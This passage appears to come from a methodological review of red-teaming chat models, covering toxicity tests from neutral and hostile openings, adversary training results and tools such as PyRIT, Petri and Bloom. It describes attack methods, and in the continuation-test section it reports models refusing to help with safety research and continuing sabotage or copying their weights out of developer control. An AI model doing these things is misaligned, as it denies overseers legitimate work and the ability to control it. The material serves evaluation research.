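| Target model | Unsafe replies, untuned adversary | Unsafe replies, best alternative | Unsafe replies, trained adversary | Log perplexity, untuned | Log perplexity, trained |
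|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.7% | 11.4% | 33.3% | 3.08 | 3.10 |
| TinyLlama | 2.9% | 12.4% | 88.8% | 2.57 | 2.09 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.6% | 7.4% | 39.0% | 3.07 | 3.67 |

The Llama results come from a later version of the paper, so comparisons are safest within a row. The untuned adversary is the control for measuring the effect of training. Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, gave unsafe replies 2.6% of the time when the conversation simply continued, so about 36 of the 39 percentage points come from the training. For GPT-2 and TinyLlama, the best alternative was a model trained to imitate RealToxicityPrompts. Messages that people had written to provoke chatbots, from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, produced toxic replies only 4.3% and 8.1% of the time.

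The likelihood term makes the attack much weaker. When the researchers removed it, toxic replies from GPT-2 rose from 33.3% to 74.9%, while log perplexity rose from 3.10 to 3.97. The higher toxicity figure therefore describes a stronger attack that used stranger messages. Removing the second term, which gave the adversary an incentive to write toxic messages, cut toxic replies to 4.5%, close to the rate with no training. The researchers think that the adversary rarely found a toxic reply without this incentive.

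GPT-2's own reply was toxic in 33.3% of cases, but the message and reply together were toxic in 85.9%, which suggests that the adversary's words were often toxic. The paper acknowledges that its adversaries generally use toxic text to get toxic text back. Although the openings were neutral, the conversation often wasn't by the time the target gave the reply that counted. The experiment therefore shows that a trained adversary can turn a calm conversation toxic within three turns, but not that the target would become toxic with a user who stayed calm.

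The messages may also not be "likely" in a useful sense, because the target's probabilities describe what the target would write, not what its users would. The human-written messages in Bot-Adversarial Dialogue had a log perplexity of 4.45 under GPT-2, well above the trained adversary's 3.10. The measure makes sense for a model that continues a text without a user, because the model could follow a likely path unaided. In a chat product, however, the user decides what to type. A better measure would use a model fitted to real users' messages, much as Lee and colleagues used one fitted to radar data.

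Averaging over the length of the message also hides large differences in probability. A 20-token message at 3.67 is about 160,000 times less probable than one at 3.07 (e^(0.60 × 20) ≈ 160,000). A very low figure can be a bad sign too. TinyLlama's trained adversary wrote messages that were more predictable than the model's normal output, which may mean that it had converged on a few stock phrases.

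*ASTPrompter* argues that low-perplexity attacks are harder to filter, more likely to come up in benign use and more valuable as examples of what a model should avoid. The first claim is plausible for filters that look for garbled text. The second depends on how well the target model's probabilities match what its users write. The earlier version of the paper left testing the third to future work.

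The results also come from a single training run for each setup, so nobody knows how much they would vary with another random seed. The targets were base models, which have learned to continue text but lack the safety training that commercial chat models receive. The most important limitation for choosing a starting state is that the researchers never ran the same adversary from toxic openings. Without that comparison, their experiment can't test the argument for neutral starts on which it is based.

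### Degrees of neutrality

*ASTPrompter* used ConvoKit's Reddit conversations because they were generally non-toxic. Two years earlier, Mehrabi and colleagues had taken their sensitive topics from ConvoKit's Reddit conversations and their neutral topics from Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of conversations about subjects covered in the encyclopedia. The two uses are compatible, since a polite comment about abortion is both non-toxic and sensitive, but "neutral" meant something different in each study. A toxicity filter removes hostile wording but leaves most divisive subjects in place.

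Mehrabi and colleagues took 50 opening sentences from each source. They had DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot trained on Reddit discussions, play both sides of a ten-turn conversation starting from each sentence, with an attack on the third turn. The attacks worked at least as well from the neutral topics as from the sensitive ones. But with only 50 conversations per source and a success rate of around 20%, a difference of up to about 16 percentage points could be due to chance.

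The wording of the attack seems to have mattered more than the topic. The adversary wrote ten candidate messages each time. When it sent the most toxic candidate, its messages had an average Perspective score of 0.61 and the replies averaged 0.21. When it sent the least toxic, its messages averaged 0.10 and the replies 0.11. This fits the results in *ASTPrompter*, where an adversary with no incentive to write toxic messages had little success.

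In a much larger study, *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) found that the source of a non-toxic message can matter a great deal. They sent forum comments to two chatbots, a small version of Meta's BlenderBot and a model trained on Twitter. They sampled a million comments from 4chan's politics board, which is known for its toxicity, and a million from Reddit. They scored each comment and reply with Perspective, and counted anything at 0.5 or above as toxic.

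They reported the four possible combinations of toxic and non-toxic comments and replies as shares of all pairs. For BlenderBot on 4chan, 5.21% of pairs were a non-toxic comment with a toxic reply. (The paper's introduction describes this as 5.21% of toxic responses, which is a slip.) Dividing by the number of comments of each kind gives the rates that a tester needs:

| Source of comments | Chatbot | Toxic replies to non-toxic comments | Toxic replies to toxic comments | Share of toxic replies that followed non-toxic comments |
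|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, movies | BlenderBot | 0.5% | 4.0% | 47% |
| Reddit, movies | TwitterBot | 1.0% | 8.1% | 45% |
| Reddit, politics | BlenderBot | 1.2% | 6.5% | 48% |
| Reddit, politics | TwitterBot | 1.7% | 13.1% | 41% |
| 4chan, politics | BlenderBot | 7.3% | 11.3% | 62% |
| 4chan, politics | TwitterBot | 3.7% | 15.3% | 38% |

BlenderBot was 14 times as likely to give a toxic reply to a non-toxic comment from 4chan as to one from the movies forum. The classifier and threshold were the same for both, and all the comments would have passed the filter. Reporting only that the openings were non-toxic therefore omits much of what determines the failure rate.

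The 4chan comments that drew toxic replies from BlenderBot were often about race, gender or politics, and many were questions. Si and colleagues grouped these comments by meaning and found that the groups with milder comments tended to draw replies that were more toxic. They took this as a sign that mild messages could provoke worse replies. But the analysis included only comments that had already drawn a toxic reply, so it can't show how often mild messages draw one. Over the full set of comments, toxic comments drew toxic replies more often than non-toxic ones in every row of the table.

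The researchers then trained GPT-2 to write more non-toxic messages like those that had drawn toxic replies. GPT-2's messages drew toxic replies from TwitterBot 23.5% of the time, about six times the rate for ordinary non-toxic comments from 4chan. With BlenderBot the rate was only 2.7%, lower than for the 4chan comments, so a tester would have found toxic replies from BlenderBot faster by using those comments.

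Si and colleagues tested single messages. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Multi-Turn Toxic Behaviors in Open-Domain Chatbots*, showed that a series of non-toxic messages can draw a toxic reply that none of them would draw alone. In one example, they asked DialoGPT five loaded but non-toxic questions, including why Americans were "so blind". The replies all scored below 0.5 for toxicity when the questions were asked separately, but the reply to the fifth scored 0.67 when they were asked in order in one conversation. They also built a chatbot to carry out such attacks, and found that 82% of the non-toxic messages that drew toxic replies in conversation would have passed a test of single messages. A filter that scores each message separately would therefore pass such a conversation as neutral.

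BlenderBot and DialoGPT were small models with little or no safety training, so a current chat model should not be expected to insult one in a hundred users who mention a film. For current models, the clearest evidence of harm after innocent openings is of bad advice, as in the *DailySafe* conversations with hidden hazards. A toxicity classifier would probably score such advice as harmless, even when it is dangerous.

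Some replies that a judge flags as toxic after neutral openings may also be false alarms. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) includes an exchange in which a red-team model asked Llama 2, a safety-trained chat model from Meta, how to find out whether a cat was a good friend. Llama 2 replied that cats are not sentient and can't be friends with humans. The answer is wrong and rather cold, but the classifier gave it a 98.7% probability of being toxic. If thousands of neutral openings produce only a handful of flagged replies, a tester can quickly read every flagged reply, which is the only way to know whether the failures are real.

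### What the filter removes

Removing toxic openings also removes the conversations where failures are most concentrated. In the four Reddit forums that Si and colleagues used, toxic comments made up 13% to 18% of the total but drew 52% to 62% of the toxic replies. If current models also fail mostly under provocation, a test that starts from calm conversations could miss the behavior that causes most of the harm.

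The failures that remain when the starting conversation is non-toxic arguably deserve separate attention. Between 38% and 48% of the toxic replies on Reddit went to people whose comments weren't toxic. A developer may reasonably consider it worse for a chatbot to insult someone who did nothing to provoke it than someone who was abusive first. Mixing the two groups would make it harder to see whether the chatbot insults people unprovoked.

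A search can also reach a tense conversation from a calm one. *ASTPrompter*'s adversaries steered toward politics, sexual content or profanity, and usually reached them within three turns. The transcript then shows how the conversation went wrong as well as how the target responded. A stored prefix that is already hostile can also include the turns that led to the hostility, but the tester has no measure of how likely those turns were.

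The second reply is weaker than it sounds, because three turns are too few to reproduce an argument that took an hour to build, and the likelihood term discourages sudden changes of tone. Some users are also angry from their first message, so their conversations have no calm stretch for the search to start from. How often this happens depends on the product's users and can't be learned from any search. A search that starts from neutral conversation will therefore tend to underrepresent these users, even if it is very good at finding failures.

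The approach used in the aircraft tests may be a better compromise. Lee and colleagues started with planes on course for a near collision because the system had not yet failed and was built to handle such situations. The equivalent for a chat model is a heated conversation in which the assistant has behaved well so far. A tester could keep these conversations, report them separately from calm ones, and also run each with an ordinary next message as a control. The control measures how much of the failure rate comes from the opening, so the test keeps most of the benefit of a neutral start without excluding angry users.

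Researchers could also measure how much the opening matters by running the same red-team model from both hostile and ordinary openings, with the same number of attempts and a control for each. Mehrabi and colleagues came fairly close to this design, but varied the topic of the opening rather than its hostility.

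## Starting from toxic or provocative conversation

Starting from an abusive or hateful conversation tests whether the model agrees with the harmful content, adds to it or steers away from it. This is separate from whether the model produces harmful content unprompted, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a chatbot that never starts an insult may still reply "I know, right?" to a racist joke.

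### Toxic and non-toxic prompts side by side

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) made an early, direct comparison of toxic and non-toxic prompts. They used Perspective, a toxicity classifier, to score sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They drew equally from four score bands instead of sampling at random because toxic sentences are rare. They then split each sentence in half, using the first half, about 12 tokens long, as the prompt and the second as the human continuation. They labeled a prompt toxic if it scored at least 0.5 on its own, so the labels include the classifier's errors.

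Language models then completed each prompt 25 times. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among the 25 completions, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one completion that scored 0.5 or more.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
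|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 87% | 50% |
| CTRL, web style | 0.73 | 0.52 | 85% | 50% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia style | 0.71 | 0.49 | 82% | 44% |

Every model produced more toxic text after toxic prompts, but non-toxic prompts still led to at least one toxic completion about half the time. With no prompt, GPT-2's toxicity probability was 33%.

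Taking the worst of 25 attempts makes the two starts look more alike than they are. If every prompt in a group were equally risky, GPT-2's 88% and 48% would correspond to about 8.1% and 2.6% per completion, which is a threefold difference rather than a twofold one.

The non-toxic prompts were also far from ordinary text. Half of the 100,000 full sentences scored at least 0.5, but only 21,744 of the prompts did, so at least a third of the 77,272 non-toxic prompts must be the first halves of toxic sentences. Some stopped just before an insult, ending with an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of". *GLaM* (2021), a Google paper that reused the prompts, likewise attributes the fairly high toxicity of the human continuations after mild prompts to the way the sentences were sampled. The table fairly compares two difficult starts, but its non-toxic columns overstate the toxicity that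 would follow everyday text.

The starting point also changed how well a remedy seemed to work. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic text, which cut its toxicity probability with no prompt by almost three-quarters, from 33% to 9%. After toxic prompts, the probability fell by only a third, from 88% to 59%.

### People who set out to provoke a chatbot

RealToxicityPrompts contains half-sentences, so it can't show how a chatbot handles a hostile person. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) paid crowdworkers to chat with bots and try to goad them into unsafe replies. Each conversation ran for 14 turns, and the worker marked every reply as safe or unsafe. The dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, has 5,784 conversations and about 79,000 messages. Annotators labeled about 40% of all messages and roughly a quarter of the bots' messages as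 offensive.

The researchers set aside 180 of these conversations for testing. Each model wrote the next reply, and three people judged it. The table compares those results with results for ordinary small talk between crowdworkers, where a classifier judged the replies. The BlenderBot here is larger than the version Si and colleagues tested.

| Model | Flagged after small talk | Unsafe after provocation |
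|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | 1.8% | 45.0% |
| BlenderBot before training on polite conversation | 8.1% | 42.8% |
| GPT-2 | 2.4% | 40.6% |

The judges differ between columns, so scores are best compared within a column. Training on polite conversation made BlenderBot much safer in small talk but no safer under provocation, where the difference of about two points could easily be chance with 180 conversations. Xu and colleagues point out that a model trained only on clean text gets no examples of how to answer an offensive message, and their models often copied what the user had written.

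The test may be somewhat too easy for a new model, because the workers tailored their provocation to whichever bot they were talking to, and the new model may not share that bot's weaknesses.

### Agreeing with an offensive comment

A reply can be harmful without containing an offensive word, for example by agreeing with an offensive comment. *Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021) introduced ToxiChat, a dataset of 2,000 Reddit threads, to measure this kind of agreement. Half the threads are a random sample, partly from forums known for toxicity, and half end with a comment that a classifier rated at least 70% likely to be offensive. DialoGPT and GPT-3 each added a reply to every thread. Five crowdworkers then labeled each message as offensive or safe, and labeled each reply as agreeing with, disagreeing with or neutral toward the earlier comments.

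Reddit users agreed with 42% of the offensive comments they replied to and 13% of the safe ones. Baheti and colleagues suspect that people mostly reply to offensive comments they agree with and ignore the rest. A chatbot has to answer everyone, so the human rate is a poor standard for it. But DialoGPT and GPT-3, both trained on text of this kind, also agreed with offensive comments almost twice as often as with safe ones.

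In another test, annotators read replies to 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment. BlenderBot's replies were offensive 13.6% of the time, against 26.0% for DialoGPT. But BlenderBot agreed with the offensive comment in 26.0% of threads, against 21.2% for DialoGPT, often opening with a phrase like "I know right?" The difference in agreement could be due to chance in a sample of this size, though an automatic classifier found a larger difference on 500 threads (24.2% against 13.8%). A tester who scored only the wording of the replies would have rated BlenderBot safer and missed how often it agreed with offensive comments.

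Agreement is harder to label than offensiveness, and the crowdworkers often differed about it. The researchers counted a reply as agreeing if at least two of the five workers thought so. A stricter rule would have lowered all of these rates.

### Dangerous requests in polite words

An opening message can also be provocative because of what it requests rather than its tone. Chern, Fan and Liu (2024), in *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*, took openings from 38,961 attempts by crowdworkers to red-team Anthropic's models, each of which comes with a harmlessness score. They kept the opening messages of the 5% with the highest scores and tested models on the top 100. One opening politely asks how to take revenge on someone without getting caught.

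Chern and colleagues don't state whether a high score means the assistant was harmful or harmless. If it means harmless, they took their openings from failed attacks, which would make the test easier than one built from successful attacks.

Such openings are mildly worded, and harmful answers to them can be too. Replies to these openings from Llama-2-7b, a base model without safety training, had an average toxicity of 0.13 according to Perspective and 0.55 according to a classifier that Chern and colleagues trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. Replies from Llama-2-7b-chat, the safety-trained version, scored 0.27 on the second classifier when the model was instructed to be harmless.

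Their experiment also tested how a model responds to another model's harmful answers. Two models each answered the opening, then twice read the other's answer and revised their own. A copy of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, began at 0.20 and reached 0.67 after reading answers from another copy that had been given harmful instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had more safety training, also began at 0.20 but ended at 0.17 after reading answers from a weaker model with harmful instructions.

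### How newer models do

The models in these four studies date from 2018 to 2023, so their rates are out of date. Comparable scores for recent models are scarce. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) checked the technical reports of models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and found no toxicity results. OpenAI's harassment rates partly overlap with toxicity rates, but OpenAI measures them on its own conversations.

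Kini and colleagues ran 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts on open models, before and after developers had trained them to reason. Average toxicity was 17.7% for the original chat models, 31.4% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, and 41.9% for those trained by imitating written reasoning. With a system prompt that prohibited toxic content, the three figures fell to 13.5%, 20.9% and 40.9%. Learning to reason, a skill unrelated to toxicity, had weakened the models' resistance to toxic prompts, and the system prompt hardly helped the imitation-trained models.

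*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1, two fairly recent open models, frequently mirrored the tone of toxic prompts, with toxicity probabilities above 98%. Models generally gave non-toxic replies to non-toxic prompts. Small open models, at least, therefore still show the contrast that Gehman and colleagues found in 2020.

Successor datasets cover more languages. For RTP-LX, human translators adapted the original prompts to 28 languages and native speakers labeled the harm, according to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026). In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) objected that translated prompts can lose the local character of an insult. They collected 425,000 prompts in 17 languages, mostly from text originally written in those languages.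 They still had to translate about 70,000, because filters had already removed nearly all toxic text from their web corpus in nine of the languages.

Jain and colleagues tested 62 models and found that the multilingual ones tended to be more toxic in languages with less training data. The effect was small for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose average toxicity rose from 0.197 in the best-resourced languages to 0.216 in the least-resourced. Later work suggests that developers can eliminate this difference. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had high failure rates in low-resource languages. After further training to refuse harmful requests, average failure rates on both multilingual datasets were between 1.0% and 3.7%, and no higher in low-resource languages. Training on English alone gave the best results on RTP-LX.

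The nearest recent equivalent to ToxiChat for large commercial models is a study by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism. ADL (2026) tested six models on antisemitic and extremist content in more than 25,000 chats. In one task, researchers gave the model an article denying the Holocaust and asked for talking points to support it. A model scored higher if it refused and explained why. Claude scored 80 out of 100, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21, according to JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*. The scores reflect ADL's view of a good answer and aren't failure rates, but the spread suggests that commercial models still differ widely in how they handle hateful material.

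A single score can hide how a model responded to a prompt. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) rates the severity of the prompt and the reply separately, so a tester can see whether the model made the conversation better or worse. It also rates relevance, which distinguishes a stock refusal from a refusal that addresses the problem. One reply in its collection repeated the prompt with an extra comma.

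### When the assistant has already misbehaved

In the tests described so far, the harm usually comes from the user. A misalignment-continuation test starts from a transcript in which the assistant has been misbehaving, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to an outside server. The tester then checks whether the model continues the misbehavior. A well-aligned model should stop, regardless of what its earlier turns contain, and ideally tell the user what went wrong.

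Anthropic found that once Claude Opus 4 believed it had begun trying to copy itself out of the company's control, it would generally continue. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test with 500 synthetic transcripts. One language model wrote the transcripts and revised them until another judged them realistic. The researchers cut each transcript shortly before a misaligned step near the end, and the target model wrote the next message. A judge decided whether that message continued the misbehavior and whether it admitted that the earlier actions were wrong.

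GPT-5.2 continued the misbehavior in about 6% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 8%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 24% and the much older Claude 3 Haiku in about 42%. A model's release date predicted its result better than its size did. Most models acknowledged the earlier misbehavior in fewer than 10% of cases, though Claude Opus 4.5 did so in about 48%, Haiku 4.5 in 38% and Sonnet 4.5 in 17%. A model that returns to its task without mentioning the misbehavior avoids making things worse, but it leaves the user unaware that, for example, someone's data has already gone to an outside server.

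These rates don't measure how often a model would start misbehaving. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four models, including Sonnet 4.5. The models acted as research assistants in a simulated AI company, where they had opportunities to sabotage safety research but the transcript contained no earlier misbehavior. None of them sabotaged the research, although Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 often refused to help. The tasks differed from those in the continuation test, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they are consistent with a model that rarely starts misbehaving and sometimes continues misbehavior already in the transcript.

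Wang and colleagues mention that Kirk and colleagues later built a similar continuation test. Low continuation rates in any such test are only partly reassuring, because some models can detect that they did not write the earlier turns.

### The case for and against a hostile start

Hostile starts are useful in practice because they give engineers more failures to study. With BlenderBot, 100 provocative conversations would produce about 45 failures, while 100 conversations of small talk would produce about two.

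Some products attract many more hostile users than others. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found that user hostility varied 13-fold between models. Most of the variation was present in users' first messages, before the model had replied, so it mainly reflected who had chosen to use each model. A developer who tests only calm conversations could therefore choose the wrong model for a product with a hostile audience, as in the earlier comparison of models A and B.

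In the same study, attempts to trick or coerce the model were concentrated in the first message, while insults and threats built up during the session. A jailbreak attempt is therefore a realistic opening message, but a prefix meant to represent an angry user should usually include the turns in which the user became angry. Those turns may well contain unhelpful replies from the assistant.

Failure rates from hostile starts are a poor guide to those in everyday conversation. BlenderBot's rate was 45% under provocation but 1.8% in small talk, and the models ranked differently in the two settings.

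The cause of a failure is also hard to identify, because a hostile opening usually differs from an ordinary one in subject as well as tone. If a model fails after an obscene rant about immigration, the obscenity may have caused the failure, or the model may handle immigration badly whatever the user's tone.

### Separating topic from tone

A matched civil control deals with this problem. The tester rewrites each hostile opening in a civil tone, keeping the topic and the request, and runs the model on both versions. Any difference in failures between them comes from the tone. Adding an ordinary topic in both tones shows how much comes from the topic. Suppose a model had these failure rates (the figures are invented):

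| Topic | Civil tone | Hostile tone |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Immigration | 2.0% | 5.0% |

The full table shows a gap in failure rate of 4.9 percentage points between hostile talk about immigration and civil talk about cooking. Topic alone accounts for 1.9 points, tone alone for 0.5, and the other 2.5 appear only when the two occur together. A tester who compared only those two kinds of conversation might attribute the whole gap to hostility. But a model trained to stay calm under insults would still fail 2% of polite users who ask about immigration.

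The control would need about 600 conversations in each tone to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2% and 5%.

Evidence on tone and topic is mixed. Mehrabi and colleagues found that the toxicity of the attacker's wording mattered more than the topic. But when Xu and colleagues advised their crowdworkers to ask open questions about sensitive topics instead of swearing, the bots wrote more unsafe messages even though the workers wrote fewer. The results may differ partly because Mehrabi and colleagues used toxicity classifiers as judges, which respond strongly to rude words, while Xu and colleagues used people, who could also recognize a calmly worded but offensive opinion. Neither study compared the same message written in two tones.

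Researchers have tested whether the tone of a prompt affects a model's accuracy. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports average accuracy of 88.7% with polite wording, 87.8% with neutral wording and 89.0% with rude wording, over ten runs each. In *Mind Your Tone* (2026), the effect of tone differed between models, so a result for one model may not hold for another. Neither finding shows that tone has no effect on safety, because a model can solve a problem correctly and still be rude to the user.

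*How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026) applies the idea to whole conversations of five turns. The user asks for harmless help with coding, factual questions, planning or writing, in English or Chinese, with varying levels of hostility. Because the task is harmless, it can't be the reason if the assistant abandons it or becomes hostile.

Rewriting a long prefix is harder than rewriting one message because the assistant's replies must still fit the user's changed messages. For example, if the tester makes an angry message polite, the assistant's apology for upsetting the user no longer makes sense. The tester can avoid this by scripting only the user's messages and having the target model write all of the assistant's turns in both versions, but the two conversations may then differ for reasons other than tone.

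Some hostile messages also can't be made civil by rewording them. A racist claim is still racist without its slurs, and a model that agrees with it has still failed. A control without the slurs can show whether they made agreement more likely, but comparing the model's response to the claim with its response to an ordinary opinion requires a conversation on another topic.

A test of whether a model continues earlier misaligned behavior could use a similar control, a transcript with the same task and tools in which the assistant acts legitimately. If the model misbehaved equally often after both transcripts, the earlier misbehavior would not be the cause.

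## Writing the opening turns by hand or by machine

A corpus almost never contains the same conversation in two tones, so a tester who wants a matched civil control usually has to write it. Testers also write openings when the real conversations are private, as teenagers' talk about self-harm generally is, or when a case is too rare for any corpus to cover. For example, Perez and colleagues tested whether the Gopher chatbot would give out contact details. They changed one line of the red-team model's instructions and got 100,000 questions asking for a phone number. The chatbot's replies contained a number 3,206 times, and some of these belonged to real people, hospitals or helplines.

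The writer has to decide what the system prompt contains, who the user is, what they want, and how they talk. The writer must also decide how many turns to write and where to stop. Stopping just before a risky request tests whether the model will agree to it, while stopping after the assistant has half agreed tests whether it will back out. The user's later messages can be fixed in advance, or a model can adapt them to the replies.

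### The first machine-written dialogues

For their adaptive dialogues, Perez and colleagues gave the red-team model a short description of a user who tries to provoke the chatbot subtly, without being too toxic. One variant also supplied the opening question, and another added two example dialogues in which people had drawn at least seven offensive replies from a chatbot. For comparison, Gopher also wrote both sides of non-adversarial dialogues using the chatbot's ordinary instructions. The researchers generated 4,000 dialogues with each method.

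With all three adversarial methods, offensive replies tended to become more common as the conversation went on. For every method, a reply was also more likely to be offensive the longer the unbroken run of offensive replies before it. Perez and colleagues concluded that a chatbot should end offensive dialogues as early as possible.

That advice assumes that one offensive reply helps cause the next, but the same pattern would appear if some dialogues were riskier from the start. Suppose 90% of dialogues carry a 2% risk of an offensive reply at every turn, the other 10% carry a 50% risk, and no reply affects any later one. The chance of an offensive reply would be 6.8% on the first turn, 37% after one offensive reply and 49% after two. A tester could distinguish the two explanations by replacing an offensive reply with a polite one, keeping the rest of the history the same, and generating the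 next reply many times from each version.

The methods for writing single opening questions differed widely in how often the questions drew offensive replies and in how repetitive the questions were. The last column gives the share of three-word sequences in the questions that were unique.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
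| Untrained red-team model | 3.7% | 2.3% | 70.5% |
| Same model, shown earlier successes | 7.7% | 7.1% | 66.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty for drifting from its starting point | 13.9% | 13.5% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 18.9% | 23.3% |
| People (Bot-Adversarial Dialogue) | 11.7% | 35.6% | 69.1% |

The most successful method was also the most repetitive, so its 42.3% success rate mostly reflects the chatbot's weakness to one kind of question. People wrote varied questions, but more than a third of the questions were offensive. The machine-written questions exposed failures that people missed. Of the 100 noun phrases most closely associated with offensive replies, 37 did not appear in the human-written dataset.

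Perez and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of questions because a language model writes about some topics more often than others. They also advise testers to read small groups of failures as well as large ones, because a failure that is rare among generated questions may be common in actual use.

### Fixed and adaptive turns

A fixed script is easy to repeat, but it can stop making sense. In a script that tests medical advice, the user might first ask what to take for a headache, then ask whether it is safe to double that dose. If the model answers the first question by asking how long the headache has lasted, the second question refers to a dose that nobody has mentioned. The model might point out the confusion or guess which drug the user means. Neither reply shows how it would treat a user who wanted to exceed a dose it had recommended.

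The longer a script is, the more likely it is that one of the model's replies won't fit the user's next line. If each reply has a 90% chance of fitting, a script with ten user messages will stay coherent to the end only 39% of the time (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). A script written with one model's habits in mind will probably break most often on models that behave differently, such as a more cautious successor.

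One solution is to fix the assistant's turns too. Microsoft's *Simulated Conversations* explains how PyRIT, the company's open-source red-teaming toolkit, can generate such a prefix. One language model plays both the attacking user and the assistant, for three exchanges by default. PyRIT stores the transcript, which the tester can replay as the opening of an attack on any other model. This saves time when the target is slow, because it doesn't have to answer the early turns. The stored conversation is coherent if the generating model plays both roles well, but it is off-policy for the new target, which might never have given those replies.

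The generating model doesn't always produce a usable prefix. In the documentation's example, the simulated user opens by refusing to help, as if it were the assistant. The two speakers then offer each other help for three exchanges, so the prefix contains no attack. The attack still succeeds after two new exchanges with the target, but PyRIT counts the prefix toward the total, so its summary reports success in five turns. A tester who read only the summary might attribute the success to a gradual build-up that never took place. Reading the prefix would reveal the mistake, and running the same attack without it would show whether a prefix helps.

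An adaptive user avoids incoherent scripts but gives every target a different conversation. A model that refuses early may face a more persistent user than one that answers, so a difference in failure rates can come partly from the user's messages. The tester also loses fine control. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bloom* that their adaptive tool is a poor choice for an experiment that changes exactly one word between test cases. For single-turn tests, the tool can send every model the same text.

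### Growing a conversation from a seed

Many current tools start from a seed, a short written instruction from which a model develops the whole conversation. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced one such open-source tool with 111 seeds. In one seed, the user believes their doctor is poisoning them through a hospital drip. The seed requires a named illness, a standard system prompt and nothing clearly implausible from the user. An "auditor", a red-team model with a wider role, writes the system prompt, plays the user and invents the results of any tools the target uses. A judge then scores the transcript.

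The auditor can also roll the conversation back and try a different message. This makes the auditor better at finding failures, but each rollback gives it another attempt, so the results don't show how often a user would see the failure on a first try.

Anthropic found that specific seeds worked best. Models were fairly weak at inventing a scenario and strategy from scratch, but good at turning one seed into a set of variants. Early auditors asked leading questions, gave up too easily after a refusal, or pressured the target into behavior that mattered only if it arose unprompted. In tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing on its own initiative, the auditor sometimes hinted that the authorities should know, so the test measured only whether the model took the hint.

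Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the collection to 181 seeds and revised the old ones. Vague seeds had led the auditor to fill the gaps with unrealistic details, so the researchers added specific names, places and background. They also added a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages before they reach the target. Together, the changes made Claude models less likely to say they were being tested.

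Making the conversations more realistic also made the results harder to interpret. The researchers had moved opportunities to misbehave to later in the conversation and surrounded them with mundane material. Some models then seemed to miss these opportunities, and several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative as a result. A lower score on such a test could mean that the model behaved better or that it missed the opportunity, and someone has to read the transcripts to find out which.

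Real materials can also make a test more realistic. When Anthropic gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and codebases for tests of cheating on coding tasks, its average "realism win rate" rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. In sufficiently extreme scenarios, the task itself was still the main thing that seemed unreal.

Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 built-in seeds and a default limit of 30 turns. The realism filter is off unless the tester turns it on, so two reports that used Petri may have used quite different conversations.

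A collection of seeds also defines a distribution over starting conversations. Running each of 181 seeds equally often gives each a weight of 1/181, regardless of how often conversations like it occur in real use. Anthropic treats the scores as meaningful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on a "largely arbitrary" mix of seeds.

Bloom is meant to measure one behavior, while Petri explores many. The tester describes the behavior, and a model works out what it would look like and writes scenarios, each with a situation, a user and a system prompt. A model then plays the user, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues generated three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behavior in their published comparison of 16 models.

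A large set of conversations can contain few distinct scenarios. At a diversity setting of 0.2, a set of 50 consists of ten scenarios with four altered versions of each. If all five versions of a scenario always had the same outcome, the 50 conversations would provide no more information than ten independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions, they would provide as much as about 17. The newer version in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* lets the tester choose the alterations, such as a changed name or added emotional pressure. Such alterations help check whether a result is stable, but they don't extend the test to new situations.

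### Does a longer conversation do more harm?

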